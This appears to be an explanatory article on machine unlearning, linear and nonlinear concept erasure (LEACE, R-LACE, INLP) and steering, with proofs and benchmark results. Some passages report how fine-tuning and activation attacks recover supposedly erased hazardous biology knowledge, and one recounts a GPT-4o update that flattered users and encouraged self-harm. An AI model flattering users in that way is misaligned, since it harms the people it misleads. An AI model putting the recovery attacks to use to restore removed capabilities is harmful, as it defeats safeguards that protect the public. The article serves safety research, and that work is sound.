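# Erasing behaviours by editing a network's representations, and whether they stay erased

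## What does it mean to erase a behaviour from a network?

In machine learning, erasure means removing a chosen concept, behaviour or piece of knowledge from a trained neural network while damaging its other abilities as little as possible. Researchers attempt it in three main ways. Linear concept erasure alters the numbers the network computes internally so that a simple classifier can no longer detect the concept in them. Steering pushes those numbers toward or away from a behaviour. Unlearning changes the stored parameters that produce those numbers.

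Privacy law drove most of the early work. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) traces the word "unlearning" to a 2015 paper by Cao and Yang, and the interest in it to the European Union's data protection rules, which give people a right to be forgotten. A company that has already trained a model on someone's data needs a way to honour that right. Developers now also want models that cannot help anyone build a biological weapon, copyright holders object to models that can reproduce their books, and other projects try to remove toxic language, bias and hidden triggers that a saboteur planted in the training data.

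Some targets of erasure are just bad habits. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version, as Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) recount in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. With reliable erasure, OpenAI could have kept the update and removed the flattery.

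### Activations, weights and directions

A language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of typically a few thousand numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. At each position, a layer mixes in information from earlier positions, transforms the result and adds it to the existing vector. The vector for "bank" starts out the same in every sentence, and the layers add the information that this bank runs beside a river. "Hidden state", "representation" and "activation" all mean the vector that a network computes at a given layer for a given input. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a probability for every possible next token, so the hidden state at position *p* predicts the token at position *p* + 1 (Lee, Kim and Jo, 2026, *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*).

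Weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine how each layer mixes and transforms the activations it receives. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed while the activations change with every input. An edit to the weights therefore needs to be made only once, whereas an edit to the activations must be repeated each time the model runs. Fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset, is the usual way both to edit the weights and to reverse such an edit.

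*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) describes knowledge as spread over many parameters, each also used in other contexts, so changing one fact can disturb unrelated ones.

Activations are easier to interpret, because concepts often correspond to directions. A direction is a vector in the same space as the activations, along which some concept or behaviour varies. To find one, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, gave a model one prompt describing it as a novice in some subject and another describing it as an expert, then subtracted the expert activation from the novice one. The resulting vector points roughly from expertise toward ignorance. For a direction *v* of length 1 and an activation *h*, the dot product *h·v* measures how far the activation lies along the direction. A linear probe is a classifier that works on the same principle.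 It learns which weighted sum of the activation's numbers best predicts a concept.

However, a network has to fit many features into a limited space, so their directions overlap. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) and much other work call this superposition. An edit aimed at one feature can therefore weaken others that overlap with it.

### Three senses of erasure

A model that learned in training the invented fact that the lighthouse at Port Ansel is green completes "The lighthouse at Port Ansel is" with "green". Its developer wants to remove this fact and might report any of three quite different results as success.

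In the weakest sense, a fact is erased when the model no longer outputs it. Suppose the developer fine-tunes the model to answer "I don't know" to questions about Port Ansel. The middle layers may still compute a vector from which a probe can read "green", with only the last few layers changing the answer. This happens in practice. Lee and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which Patil and colleagues ran the intermediate activations of edited models through the models' own output step and recovered answers that the edit had supposedly deleted.

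A stronger result is that the activations no longer carry the fact. The developer trains the model to produce useless activations whenever Port Ansel comes up, and a probe finds no colour at any layer. The weights that linked the lighthouse to green may be almost unchanged, because a small change in an earlier layer disrupts the computation before it reaches them. Somebody then fine-tunes the model on other facts about the town, such as the name of its ferry. This removes the disruption, and "green" comes back. The new training text never mentioned the lighthouse, so the colour must have come from the weights.

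Work on hazardous biology shows the same gap. Li and colleagues applied an early version of a method now known as RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), then trained linear probes on every layer of the edited models. The probes did only slightly better than guessing, which they took as evidence that the method did more than mask the knowledge. A year later Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, applied RMU to a different model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Its accuracy on a biology test fell from 70% to 26%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Of six attacks that altered activations or weights, the most effective raised accuracy to 57%. Some of those attacks trained the model on biology papers, so new learning may explain part of the recovery, but probably not most of it. Che and colleagues could undo leading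 unlearning methods within 16 steps of fine-tuning, which is far too few to teach a model much biology.

In the strongest sense, erasing a fact means that the weights no longer hold it. After fine-tuning on the ferry and the harbour, the model could still only guess about the lighthouse. It might still output "green", either because it guessed correctly or because a user pasted a tourist leaflet containing the answer into the prompt. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested models that had never learned certain biology material because the training data left it out. The models did badly on questions from memory but well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Deployed systems add search tools and stored notes, and in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) conclude that testing a model alone cannot show that information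 has been removed from the system around it.

Shankar and colleagues use a similar scale, which runs from behavioural suppression through weakened representations to true forgetting. True forgetting requires slightly more than the absence of a fact, because the model must match one that never trained on the data. None of the methods they reviewed achieves this.

### Facts and tendencies

The lighthouse's colour is information, which a model either has or lacks. Flattering the user is a tendency, and the aim of erasing it is a model that does not flatter by default but can still recognise flattery and write a gushing wedding toast on request. "The weights no longer hold it" is a much vaguer goal for a default than for a fact.

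Researchers use different data for erasing knowledge and erasing tendencies. In *RepSelect*, Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026) test their method on three bodies of knowledge (biological hazards, cyberattacks, and facts about real people) and two tendencies (abusive text about animals, and sycophancy). For knowledge, they contrast the unwanted material with harmless text from a similar field. For tendencies, they pair each bad example with a harmless one that has the same prompt or context, so that training targets the behaviour rather than the topic.

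Skills fall somewhere in between. A 2024 post, *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, argues that most skills rest on removable information. Writing Python, for example, requires knowing Python's syntax. The post concedes that removal cannot stop a model from using permitted knowledge for a forbidden purpose. A model could help a criminal with the same knowledge it uses to help students with hacking exercises.

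Facts also lack clear boundaries. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, ask whether a model that has "forgotten" that Paris is the capital of France may still state that the Eiffel Tower stands in the French capital. Somebody has to decide, because the training data cannot settle it.

### Forget sets, retain sets and the retrained model

Most unlearning methods start from two collections of text. The forget set contains the data whose influence the developer wants to remove, or examples of the unwanted knowledge or behaviour. The retain set contains data on which the model must still perform well. A typical method changes the model's behaviour on the forget set while preserving it on the retain set.

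The usual ideal is a model trained again from scratch on everything except the forget set. Such a model cannot hide what it never saw, and it also settles how much should disappear. If a dozen documents mention the green lighthouse and one person asks for the deletion of theirs, the retrained model will still complete the sentence with "green", and so should a correctly unlearned one. Triantafillou and colleagues give the standard formal version. Training involves chance, so the comparison is between two probability distributions over models. For every set *R* of possible models,

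Pr[retrained model in *R*] ≤ *e*^ε · Pr[unlearned model in *R*] + δ,

and the same must hold with the two models swapped. When ε and δ are both zero, nobody could tell from the finished weights which procedure had produced them.

This remains an ideal because it takes so much computation. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) describes an early compromise, SISA training, which splits the data into shards so that a deletion requires retraining on only some of it. The paper judges that even this takes too much computation for models with billions of parameters. Retraining from a partly trained model takes less, but may not erase the behaviour. In *Suppression or Deletion*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) took an image classifier already trained on a large general collection and retrained it on a smaller set without birds. It then recognised no birds. When they copied amplified bird features from the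 original classifier into its middle layers, it labelled more than 95% of bird pictures correctly. They infer that features from the earlier training had survived. But because the bird features came from outside the retrained classifier, the experiment is stronger evidence that its later layers could still use them.

For hazardous knowledge, the retrained model rarely exists even as a reference, because researchers mostly work on models whose training data they do not control, and they cannot list every document from which a model learned virology. Yoon and colleagues would therefore stop calling this work "machine unlearning" and keep the term for matching a retrained model on precisely specified data. Triantafillou and colleagues propose nearly the reverse. They call that matching task "untraining" and reserve "unlearning" for removing a whole concept using a sample of examples, though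 the term is currently used for both.

### What the benchmarks measure

Without a retrained model to compare against, researchers use tests. The most common one for hazardous knowledge is WMDP-Bio, the biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark by Li and colleagues. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%. The experts who wrote the test left out truly dangerous material and asked about knowledge that is closely related to it or leads up to it. To check this proxy, Li and colleagues compared the public questions with 122 biosecurity questions that they considered too sensitive to publish. Two models scored about the same on the private questions as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning.

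O'Brien and colleagues found that a model can score 46% on WMDP-Bio without knowing any biology, by always choosing the longest option. A model that lacked only the biology could still use this shortcut to score above chance (25%), so a score right at chance may reflect disrupted processing rather than missing knowledge. The test also measures only outputs, so a low score establishes erasure in the weakest of the three senses.

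To check for damage, researchers use MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge across 57 subjects from law to philosophy. The average score can hide losses in individual subjects. After Li and colleagues applied their unlearning method, the overall score barely changed and the college biology score held up, but the virology score dropped sharply.

### Who might try to recover what was erased

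How much erasure is enough depends on who is trying to undo it. The weakest attacker can only type prompts and read the output, but can still reword a question, switch languages or put worked examples before the question. Against casual attempts like these, a model that has merely stopped producing the answer may be good enough.

A customer of a fine-tuning service can do more. The customer uploads training examples, the provider trains the model on them, and the customer then queries the new version without seeing its weights. Che and colleagues cite a 2023 result in which Qi and colleagues broke the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 with as few as ten examples. But the provider can still screen the uploads or withdraw the model.

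Anyone who holds the weights, whether they downloaded an open-weight model or stole a closed one, faces no such supervision. They can switch off any external filter, read and alter activations, and fine-tune for as long as their money lasts. The developer cannot recall the weights either. OpenAI could withdraw its flattering GPT-4o update, but it cannot recall gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month. Casper and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any safeguard, since even a model with no trace of the knowledge can learn it. They write that practical defences against this attacker can at best make harmful fine-tuning sufficiently onerous.

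## What does linear concept erasure guarantee, and what escapes it?

Linear concept erasure grew out of work on word embeddings, an older technique that gives each word one fixed vector whatever the sentence. In 2016, Bolukbasi and colleagues tried to remove gender stereotypes from such vectors. They took pairs of words such as "he" and "she", subtracted one vector from the other, and found the direction along which these differences varied most. They then removed that direction from the vectors of other words. For a direction *v* of length 1, removal replaces each vector *x* with *x* − (*x·v*)*v*. This orthogonal projection moves *x* to the nearest point with no component along *v*.

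The approach works only if all the gender information in the vectors lies along one direction or a handful of directions. In *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022) call this assumption the linear bias subspace hypothesis. They also cite Gonen and Goldberg (2019), who showed that the 2016 projection left some of the bias behind.

### Finding the direction to remove

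An obvious fix is to keep projecting until linear classifiers can no longer predict the concept. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), from 2020, trains a linear classifier to predict the concept, projects out the direction of the classifier's weights, and repeats with a new classifier on what remains. This eventually works, but it can also remove a lot of other information.

INLP can remove more than it needs to, as an example with a two-coordinate activation shows. Let the concept *z* be +1 or −1 with equal chance, and let *n* be independent noise with mean 0 and variance 1. The activation has coordinates *x*₁ = *z* + *n* and *x*₂ = *n*. Subtracting *x*₂ from *x*₁ gives *z* exactly, so the best linear predictor has weights (1, −1), and INLP projects out that direction. Both coordinates become *n* + *z*/2. A second classifier can still predict *z* from these, though less accurately, so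 INLP projects out the one remaining direction, which sets the whole activation to zero and removes the noise as well. Deleting *x*₁ alone would have been enough, because *x*₂ contains no information about *z*.

Removing the direction that best predicts a concept therefore does not always make the concept impossible to predict. Ravfogel and colleagues prove this for linear regression, where the right direction to remove is the covariance between the activation and the concept. In the example, *x*₁ has covariance 1 with *z* and *x*₂ has covariance 0, so the direction to remove is (1, 0).

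For classification they had no such formula, so they set up a game. A linear classifier with weights θ tries to predict the concept from the projected activation *Px*, while the projection *P*, which may remove only *k* directions, tries to make the classifier's loss as large as possible:

min over θ, max over *P*, of the sum of loss(*y*, θᵀ*Px*).

The set of projections is hard to search because the average of two projections is usually not a projection. R-LACE (relaxed linear adversarial concept erasure) avoids this problem by searching over all such averages, alternating small updates to θ and *P*. It needs to remove far fewer dimensions than INLP. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) compares the two on a signal for correctness in five language models. It measures AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a random correct example above a random incorrect one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.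 AUC ranged from 0.77 to 0.94 before erasure. R-LACE reduced it to about 0.5 in every model, whereas 32 rounds of INLP left it between 0.58 and 0.75.

### Guardedness

R-LACE searches for a good projection but has no criterion for when one is good enough. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) gives an exact condition, based on guardedness. Guardedness is defined relative to a family of predictors and a loss, which is a score for how wrong a prediction is. Activations guard a concept if no predictor in the family achieves a lower expected loss than the best constant guess, which ignores the activation. Linear guardedness requires this for all predictors of the form *b* + *Ax*, where *x* is the activation, and for every convex loss. A loss is convex if the average of two predictions never has a higher loss than the average of their two losses. Squared error and cross-entropy,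 the usual loss for training classifiers, are both convex.

Belrose and colleagues prove that activations linearly guard a concept exactly when every class has the same mean activation.

Suppose first that all the class means equal the overall mean μ. Take any linear predictor and replace each activation by the mean of its class. Because the loss is convex, this averaging cannot raise the expected loss (Jensen's inequality). But all the class means are μ, so the predictor now gives the same output every time:

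E[loss(*b* + *AX*, *Z*)] ≥ E[loss(*b* + *A*·E[*X*|*Z*], *Z*)] = E[loss(*b* + *A*μ, *Z*)].

The right-hand side is the loss of a constant guess, so the predictor never beat one.

For the converse, suppose that no linear predictor beats the best constant guess under cross-entropy, which gives each class *i* its frequency *p*ᵢ. Now let the score for class *i* also depend on the activation through a weight vector *w*ᵢ. At *w*ᵢ = 0, the gradient of the expected loss with respect to *w*ᵢ is *p*ᵢ(μ − μᵢ), where μᵢ is the mean activation of class *i* and μ is the overall mean. If μᵢ differed from μ, moving *w*ᵢ slightly in the direction μᵢ − μ would give a linear predictor with lower loss than the constant guess, contradicting the assumption. So every μᵢ equals μ.

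The covariance between the activation and membership of class *i* is *p*ᵢ(μᵢ − μ), so the class means are equal exactly when these covariances are all zero. An edit of the form *Px* + *b* multiplies the matrix of covariances Σ_XZ by *P*, so it achieves linear guardedness exactly when *P*Σ_XZ = 0. For a concept with two values, the only direction to remove is the difference between the two class means. Several earlier methods had in effect already removed this direction, without a proof that doing so was enough.

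The theorem also implies that any linear score computed from guarded activations has the same average in every class. For example, a linear formula that predicted salaries from gender-guarded vectors would give men and women the same average prediction.

The guarantee applies only to the distribution of text used to compute the class means. For text in another language or an unusual style, the class means may differ again, and the theorem does not rule this out.

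### LEACE in three steps

Many matrices satisfy *P*Σ_XZ = 0, including the zero matrix, which erases everything. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is the edit that satisfies it with the smallest mean squared change to the activations:

*r*(*x*) = *x* − *W*⁺*QW*(*x* − μ).

The formula has three steps. *W* whitens the data, which means that it rescales and mixes the coordinates until they are uncorrelated and each has variance 1. *Q* then projects onto the directions that covary with the concept in the whitened space. *W*⁺ undoes the whitening, which turns the result back into ordinary coordinates, and the formula subtracts it from *x*. (Formally, *W* is the inverse square root of the covariance matrix of the activations, *Q* is the orthogonal projection onto the column space of *W*Σ_XZ, and the raised plus sign marks a pseudoinverse, which does the job of an inverse when some directions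 have no variance.)

The formula simplifies when the concept has two values and the covariance matrix Σ is invertible. LEACE then computes the score *s*(*x*) = δᵀΣ⁻¹(*x* − μ) / δᵀΣ⁻¹δ, where δ is the vector of covariances between *x* and the concept, and subtracts *s*(*x*) times δ from *x*. The score is a rescaled version of the best linear prediction of the concept.

In the running example, δ = (1, 0) and Σ has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1). The score is *x*₁ − *x*₂, so LEACE subtracts it from the first coordinate and maps (*x*₁, *x*₂) to (*x*₂, *x*₂). The change is *z*, whose mean square is 1. An orthogonal projection along δ gives (0, *x*₂) instead, a change of *x*₁, whose mean square is 2. INLP's two rounds set both coordinates to zero, a change with mean square 3.

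Erasure requires only that certain directions go to zero. Because *x*₂ still holds the noise that used to be part of *x*₁, LEACE can put that noise back without reintroducing the concept. Earlier work had assumed that orthogonal projections must be best because they move each point to the nearest point of a chosen subspace, but the erasure requirement leaves the choice of subspace open.

Linear concept erasure fails if it only shrinks the unwanted direction. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) studies a soft filter that scales activations down along chosen directions without setting any to zero. Such a filter is invertible, so if it divides a direction by ten, a newly fitted probe can multiply its weight by ten and read the concept as before. Averaged over three models and seven target concepts, the balanced accuracy of a fresh linear probe was 89.3% both before and after filtering.

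### LEACE on real models

Belrose and colleagues first tried LEACE on BERT, a text encoder from 2018, using short biographies labelled by gender and profession. They took one vector per biography from BERT's last layer and removed gender from each vector. Linear classifiers then predicted gender no better than chance. R-LACE came close to this result, but INLP did not. LEACE ran about a hundred times faster than R-LACE because it needs no search.

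The edit only slightly reduced accuracy at predicting a person's profession, from 79.3% to 77.3%, and it improved fairness by more. A profession's true-positive-rate gap is the difference between the share of its women and the share of its men whom the classifier places in it correctly. The typical gap across professions (a root mean square) fell from 0.198 to 0.084. The correlation between a profession's gap and the proportion of women working in it also fell, from 0.867 to 0.392.

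Belrose and colleagues then refitted the profession classifier on the erased vectors. Its accuracy recovered a little, to 78.1%, and the gap went back up to 0.158. Much of the fairness gain had therefore come from using an old classifier whose shortcuts no longer worked on the erased vectors. This is consistent with the theorem, which makes the average vector for women equal to the average vector for men across the whole collection. The theorem does not constrain differences between women and men within a single profession, such as nursing, and a refitted classifier can use any that remain.

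They also used erasure to test which concepts a network relies on. If a model gets worse when it loses a concept, it presumably needed that concept, provided that the edit broke nothing else. INLP falls far short of this condition. Erasing parts of speech (18 tags, such as noun and verb) from a single BERT layer took INLP 20 rounds and 360 dimensions, and a linear classifier could still predict the tags better than always guessing the most common one. LEACE needed 17 dimensions. The choice of eraser also changed the conclusion about where the model relies most on parts of speech. INLP did the most damage at layer 6, while LEACE did little until layer 8 and the most at layer 11.

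Because LEACE is so efficient, Belrose and colleagues could apply it to every layer of a model, which they call concept scrubbing. Editing one layer changes the activations that reach all later layers, so erasers fitted to the unedited model may fail when they all run together. Concept scrubbing therefore fits LEACE to the first layer and applies it, then fits LEACE to the second layer using the edited activations, and continues this way through the last layer. In some models this made the activations grow without limit. Belrose and colleagues fixed the problem by blending in some of the orthogonal projection. This preserves the erasure guarantee because any blend of two matrices that satisfy *P*Σ_XZ = 0 also satisfies it.

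"LEACE: Perfect linear concept erasure in closed form" reports scrubbing part-of-speech information from seven language models and, as a control, removing a random subspace with the same number of dimensions. The scores below, for four of the models, are the average number of bits needed to predict each byte of text, so lower is better. SAL is an earlier eraser that uses an orthogonal projection. The last row is a baseline that uses only how common each token is and ignores context.

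| | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 30B | Pythia 160M | Pythia 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| Random erasure | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| LEACE | 1.73 | 1.96 | 2.79 | 3.20 |
| SAL | 3.24 | 3.16 | 3.53 | 4.69 |
| Token frequencies only | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.66 | 2.66 |

Erasing part of speech had a large effect, whereas random erasure had almost none. Belrose and colleagues conclude that language models rely heavily on linearly encoded part-of-speech information, and that SAL would have led them to overestimate this reliance.

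LEACE may also overestimate how much a model relies on a concept. After scrubbing, three of the four Pythia models did worse than the baseline that ignores context. A model that had lost only its grasp of grammar should do at least as well as that baseline, so the edit probably also gave later layers activations unlike any in training. The control would not reveal this, because it removes the same number of dimensions but does not match how far the activations move. A few random dimensions out of several thousand are likely to hold very little of the variance. Belrose and colleagues call for experiments that erase much narrower concepts than part of speech and measure behaviour.

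### What a linear reader cannot see

Suppose an activation is a single number *x*. In one class it is +1 or −1 with equal chance, and in the other it is +3 or −3 with equal chance. Both classes have mean 0, so *x* linearly guards the class. Its covariance with the class is zero, so LEACE leaves the data unchanged. But a nonlinear classifier can still recover the class every time from *x*², which is 1 in the first class and 9 in the second.

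The example also shows that the theorem does not limit the accuracy of every linear classifier. A classifier that assigns *x* to the second class whenever it exceeds 2 is a linear threshold, and it is right 75% of the time on balanced data. Guardedness does not exclude it, because the proof covers only convex losses and the number of errors is not a convex loss. Logistic regression, which minimises cross-entropy, would learn a weight of zero here and perform at chance. A linear probe's failure therefore shows only that it could not do better than chance on the loss used to train it.

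A subtler leak can appear when somebody trains a further classifier on the guarded activations. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) gives an example with four clusters of points, one in each quadrant of a plane. The concept is true in the upper right and lower left, and false in the other two. Each class then has its mean at the centre, and no straight line separates them. A classifier with four labels, one per quadrant, computes a linear score for each label and picks the highest, as the last step of a language model does with tokens. Its chosen label identifies the quadrant, and therefore whether the concept is true. Picking the highest score is a nonlinear step, which undermines researchers' earlier argument that a language model's final layer could not recover a linearly erased concept because that layer is linear.

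With only two labels this leak is impossible under one assumption. The output of a two-way classifier depends on which side of a single boundary a point falls, so guessing the concept from that output is itself a linear threshold. If the activations guard the concept against thresholds, nothing gets through. (The ±1 and ±3 data do not meet the assumption, given the threshold at 2.)

Ravfogel and colleagues used R-LACE to erase gender from BERT vectors of biographies, after which linear models predicted gender at most two percentage points better than always guessing the majority gender. Classifiers for pairs of professions leaked very little information about gender. But when the researchers deliberately trained a classifier to encode gender in its labels, between four and eight labels were enough to recover it almost completely. Ordinary profession classifiers aren't trained to do this,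 so the result shows what an adversary could extract but is weaker evidence about accidental leaks.

The layers after an edit apply nonlinear functions to the activations, so linearly erasing a concept at one layer does not guarantee that later layers cannot use it. Belrose and colleagues had some reason for optimism, because interpretability research has often found concepts encoded along directions, so networks may keep little in nonlinear form.

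Newer measurements are less encouraging. In *MANCE*, Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) erased three concepts (gender, sycophancy and the safety of a response) from the middle layer of 13 language models with up to 27 billion parameters. After LEACE, a small neural network trained as a probe still beat the majority guess by 18 to 19 percentage points on average. When they also removed the largest differences between the classes' covariances, the probe's advantage fell to about 9 points. So around half of what LEACE left resembled the ±1 and ±3 example, where the classes share a mean but differ in spread.

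The average hides large differences between concepts. Avitan and colleagues regard sycophancy as a case that linear methods already solve, while gender is the hardest of the three. Even so, LEACE on its own brought the probe within half a point of chance in only 5 of the 39 combinations of model and concept. A probe may also be able to read a concept that the model doesn't use. None of these experiments measured what the models wrote after the edit, which is what matters to someone who ablates a direction to change behaviour.

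### The cost of stopping nonlinear readers

To prevent every possible classifier from recovering the concept, an eraser must make the whole distribution of activations, not just the mean, the same in every class. This makes the edited activation statistically independent of the concept.

*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) introduced LEOPARD, which uses an orthogonal projection to try to make the class distributions match. Training adjusts the projection to shrink the distance between the distributions, measured with a kernel, a function that scores how similar two points are. With the kernel they chose, the distance is zero only if the distributions coincide. The method works better after a first pass with LEACE, because approximately matched distributions can still differ slightly in their means, and a linear classifier can detect that difference.

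With 50 of BERT's 768 dimensions kept, a nonlinear probe's accuracy on gender in the biographies dropped from 99.4% to 54.1%, and accuracy on profession dropped from 80.0% to 54.1%. Keeping 150 dimensions gave a better trade-off, with 55.9% for gender and 65.5% for profession. In both cases, gender accuracy stayed slightly above the 53.5% achieved by always guessing the majority. Erasing gender against nonlinear probes lowered profession accuracy by 14 to 26 points, compared with two points for linear probes.

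Some loss is unavoidable when the erased concept is correlated with something worth keeping. If most nurses in the data are women, a vector that identifies someone as a nurse also indicates that the person is probably a woman. Vectors that are independent of gender therefore cannot identify every profession correctly. It is harder to say how much of the measured loss comes from this correlation, and how much from an eraser that removes more than it needs to or a representation that mixes gender with other information.

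In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) present a method, Obliviator, that trains a series of small networks. Each network reduces a kernel measure of the dependence between activation and concept, and between rounds the method rearranges the activations so that useful information is easier to preserve. Testing after each round let them plot the whole path from no erasure to full erasure. In their tests, the best earlier methods stopped improving while nonlinear probes were still 8 to 14 points above chance, whereas Obliviator brought the probes down to roughly chance level.

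The loss of accuracy varied with the model. On BERT, fully erasing gender reduced accuracy on profession considerably. On activations from a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, it reduced accuracy only a little, provided that Obliviator could use the profession labels while erasing. The biographies were the same for both models, so the correlation between gender and profession cannot explain the whole loss with BERT. Much of it must come from the way BERT mixes the two. The DeepSeek result depended on the profession labels, but someone who wants to erase a concept from a general-purpose model does not have labels for everything else the model should retain.

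In MANCE, Avitan and colleagues train a nonlinear probe, find the change to the activations that would most disrupt its predictions, and keep only the part of that change that lies along directions in which nearby natural activations vary. After a number of small steps, they train a new probe and continue. Their strongest version starts with LEACE and a covariance correction. With the loss in profession accuracy capped at five points, it reduced gender prediction to chance in 12 of 13 models, while Obliviator did so in none. Without the restriction to natural directions, the same procedure left leaks of 6 to 10 points averaged over the three concepts, so the restriction seems to matter.

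These methods lack a proof like LEACE's. In the MANCE experiments, "chance" refers to the performance of a probe with 128 hidden units, and a larger probe, or one trained on more data, might still detect the concept. Elazar and Goldberg found something similar in 2018 in networks trained against an adversary that tried to detect a concept. By the end of training the adversary could no longer detect it, but a newly trained classifier often could.

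### Perfect erasure

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) works out how much information anyone could keep after erasing a concept completely. Let *X* be the original activation, *Z* the concept, and *T* the edited activation, which the eraser computes from *X* alone. If *T* is independent of *Z*, then

I(*T*; *X*) = I(*T*; *X* | *Z*) ≤ H(*X* | *Z*).

I(*T*; *X*) is the information, in bits, that the edited activation retains about the original. H(*X* | *Z*) is the uncertainty about the original that remains once the concept is known. The bound makes intuitive sense, since the information worth keeping is what the concept does not already determine.

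The ±1 and ±3 example reaches the bound. With balanced classes, *X* takes four equally likely values, which is two bits of information. Knowing the class leaves one bit, the sign. An eraser that keeps the sign and discards the size retains that bit, and because the sign is equally likely to be positive or negative in both classes, no classifier of any kind can recover the class. This eraser is nonlinear. An edit of the form *Px* + *b* could remove the class here only by deleting *x* altogether.

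More generally, an eraser can reach the bound when the class distributions are rearrangements of one another, with the same probabilities attached to different points. The eraser then pairs up the points and maps both points in each pair to the same value. Otherwise, perfect erasure is still possible but loses more information. In synthetic tests where the true distributions were known, this construction erased the concept completely and reached the bound whenever the classes matched. LEACE and INLP preserved plenty of information but leaked the concept, and two nonlinear methods hid the concept by collapsing the activations into a small region.

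Two things limit the use of this construction in a language model. First, it needs a finite list of possible activations with known probabilities, and no activation can occur in more than one class. Real activations have thousands of continuous coordinates, so anyone who applies it has to estimate the distributions from samples, and the guarantee is only as good as the estimate. Second, the information an eraser retains, measured in bits, may not be useful. In the four-point example, an eraser could instead pair +1 with −3 and −1 with +3. It would still retain one bit and hide the class perfectly, but it would lose the sign, which was the only meaningful information left.

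Long before most of these results, Belrose and colleagues conjectured that editing activations to hide a concept from every nonlinear reader, without destroying other content, is intractable unless one knows in detail how the data arose. They argue that erasing a concept should be at least as hard as extracting it. In the worst case, the activation could contain the concept in encrypted form. A reader with the key could decode it, but someone trying to erase it would see only noise and couldn't tell which parts to remove. Belrose and colleagues add that erasers built for one kernel had tended to fail against readers that use another.

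Nobody has shown that trained networks encrypt anything, so the worst case may be far from typical. But Belrose and colleagues worry that training a network with concept scrubbing switched on might push the concept into a nonlinear form that LEACE could not remove.

*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) later made the conjecture's exception for data of known origin more precise. It assumes that each activation arises from two independent ingredients, the concept and everything else, and that no two combinations of ingredients produce the same activation. An encoder is trained to turn *X* into an edited version *T*, and a decoder is trained to rebuild *X* from *T* and the concept. If *T* is independent of the concept and the rebuilding is perfect, then *T* has lost only the concept. This is because *X* and *T* determine each other for a fixed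 value of the concept, so *T* retains all of H(*X* | *Z*), the most that the bound allows. In the four-point example, *T* is the sign, and the decoder multiplies it by 1 or 3 according to the class.

This gives a developer a target, but Simai and colleagues state that their guarantee applies to a finished eraser that meets both conditions exactly, and that ordinary training on a finite sample may not produce one. The independence assumption is also strong. Gender and profession violate it in the biographies, and a hazardous topic that shares most of its vocabulary with ordinary biology would also violate it. In simulations with mild violations, the method still worked well, though losses grew as the dependence grew. On real activations, it balanced erasure and usefulness better than Obliviator, but the evidence that the concept was gone again came from statistical tests and probes on held-out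 data.

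## Can a behaviour be removed by steering or ablating a direction?

A developer can reduce flattery by finding a direction along which a network's answers become more or less flattering, and pushing the activations toward less flattery. The developer doesn't need to make flattery undetectable inside the network, as linear concept erasure tries to do.

In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) describe the usual way to find a direction, which is to take a difference in means. They run the model on one set of prompts that brings out a behaviour and another that does not. At a chosen layer, they record the activation at the last token of each prompt, average each set, and subtract one average from the other. They divide the result by its length to get a direction *d* of length 1. Other researchers average over the tokens of the model's answers instead.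 For a concept with two values, the difference in means is also the only direction LEACE has to remove.

The difference includes everything that distinguishes the two sets. If the flattering examples are mostly about poetry and the blunt ones mostly about tax, *d* points partly from tax toward poetry. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) deliberately introduced such a confound by taking about 90% of their examples from one group of topics. The mean-difference vector then had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the topic direction (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle), and its steering score fell from 0.57 to 0.31 out of 2. Removing the topic direction from the vector brought the score back to 0.58.

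### Subtracting, projecting and capping

Suppose an activation has two numbers, the first of which rises with flattery while the second concerns the topic. Honest answers average (1, 2) and flattering ones (3, 2). The difference is (2, 0), so *d* = (1, 0). A developer can use it in at least three ways:

- subtract a fixed amount, *h* − α*d*, here with α = 2;
- project the component out, *h* − (*h·d*)*d*, which is directional ablation;
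- cap the component at a threshold τ, *h* − max(*h·d* − τ, 0)*d*, here with τ = 1.5.

| Answer | Original | Subtract 2 | Project out | Cap at 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering | (3, 2) | (1, 2) | (0, 2) | (1.5, 2) |
| Honest and warm | (1.5, 2) | (−0.5, 2) | (0, 2) | (1.5, 2) |
| Honest and blunt | (0.5, 2) | (−1.5, 2) | (0, 2) | (0.5, 2) |

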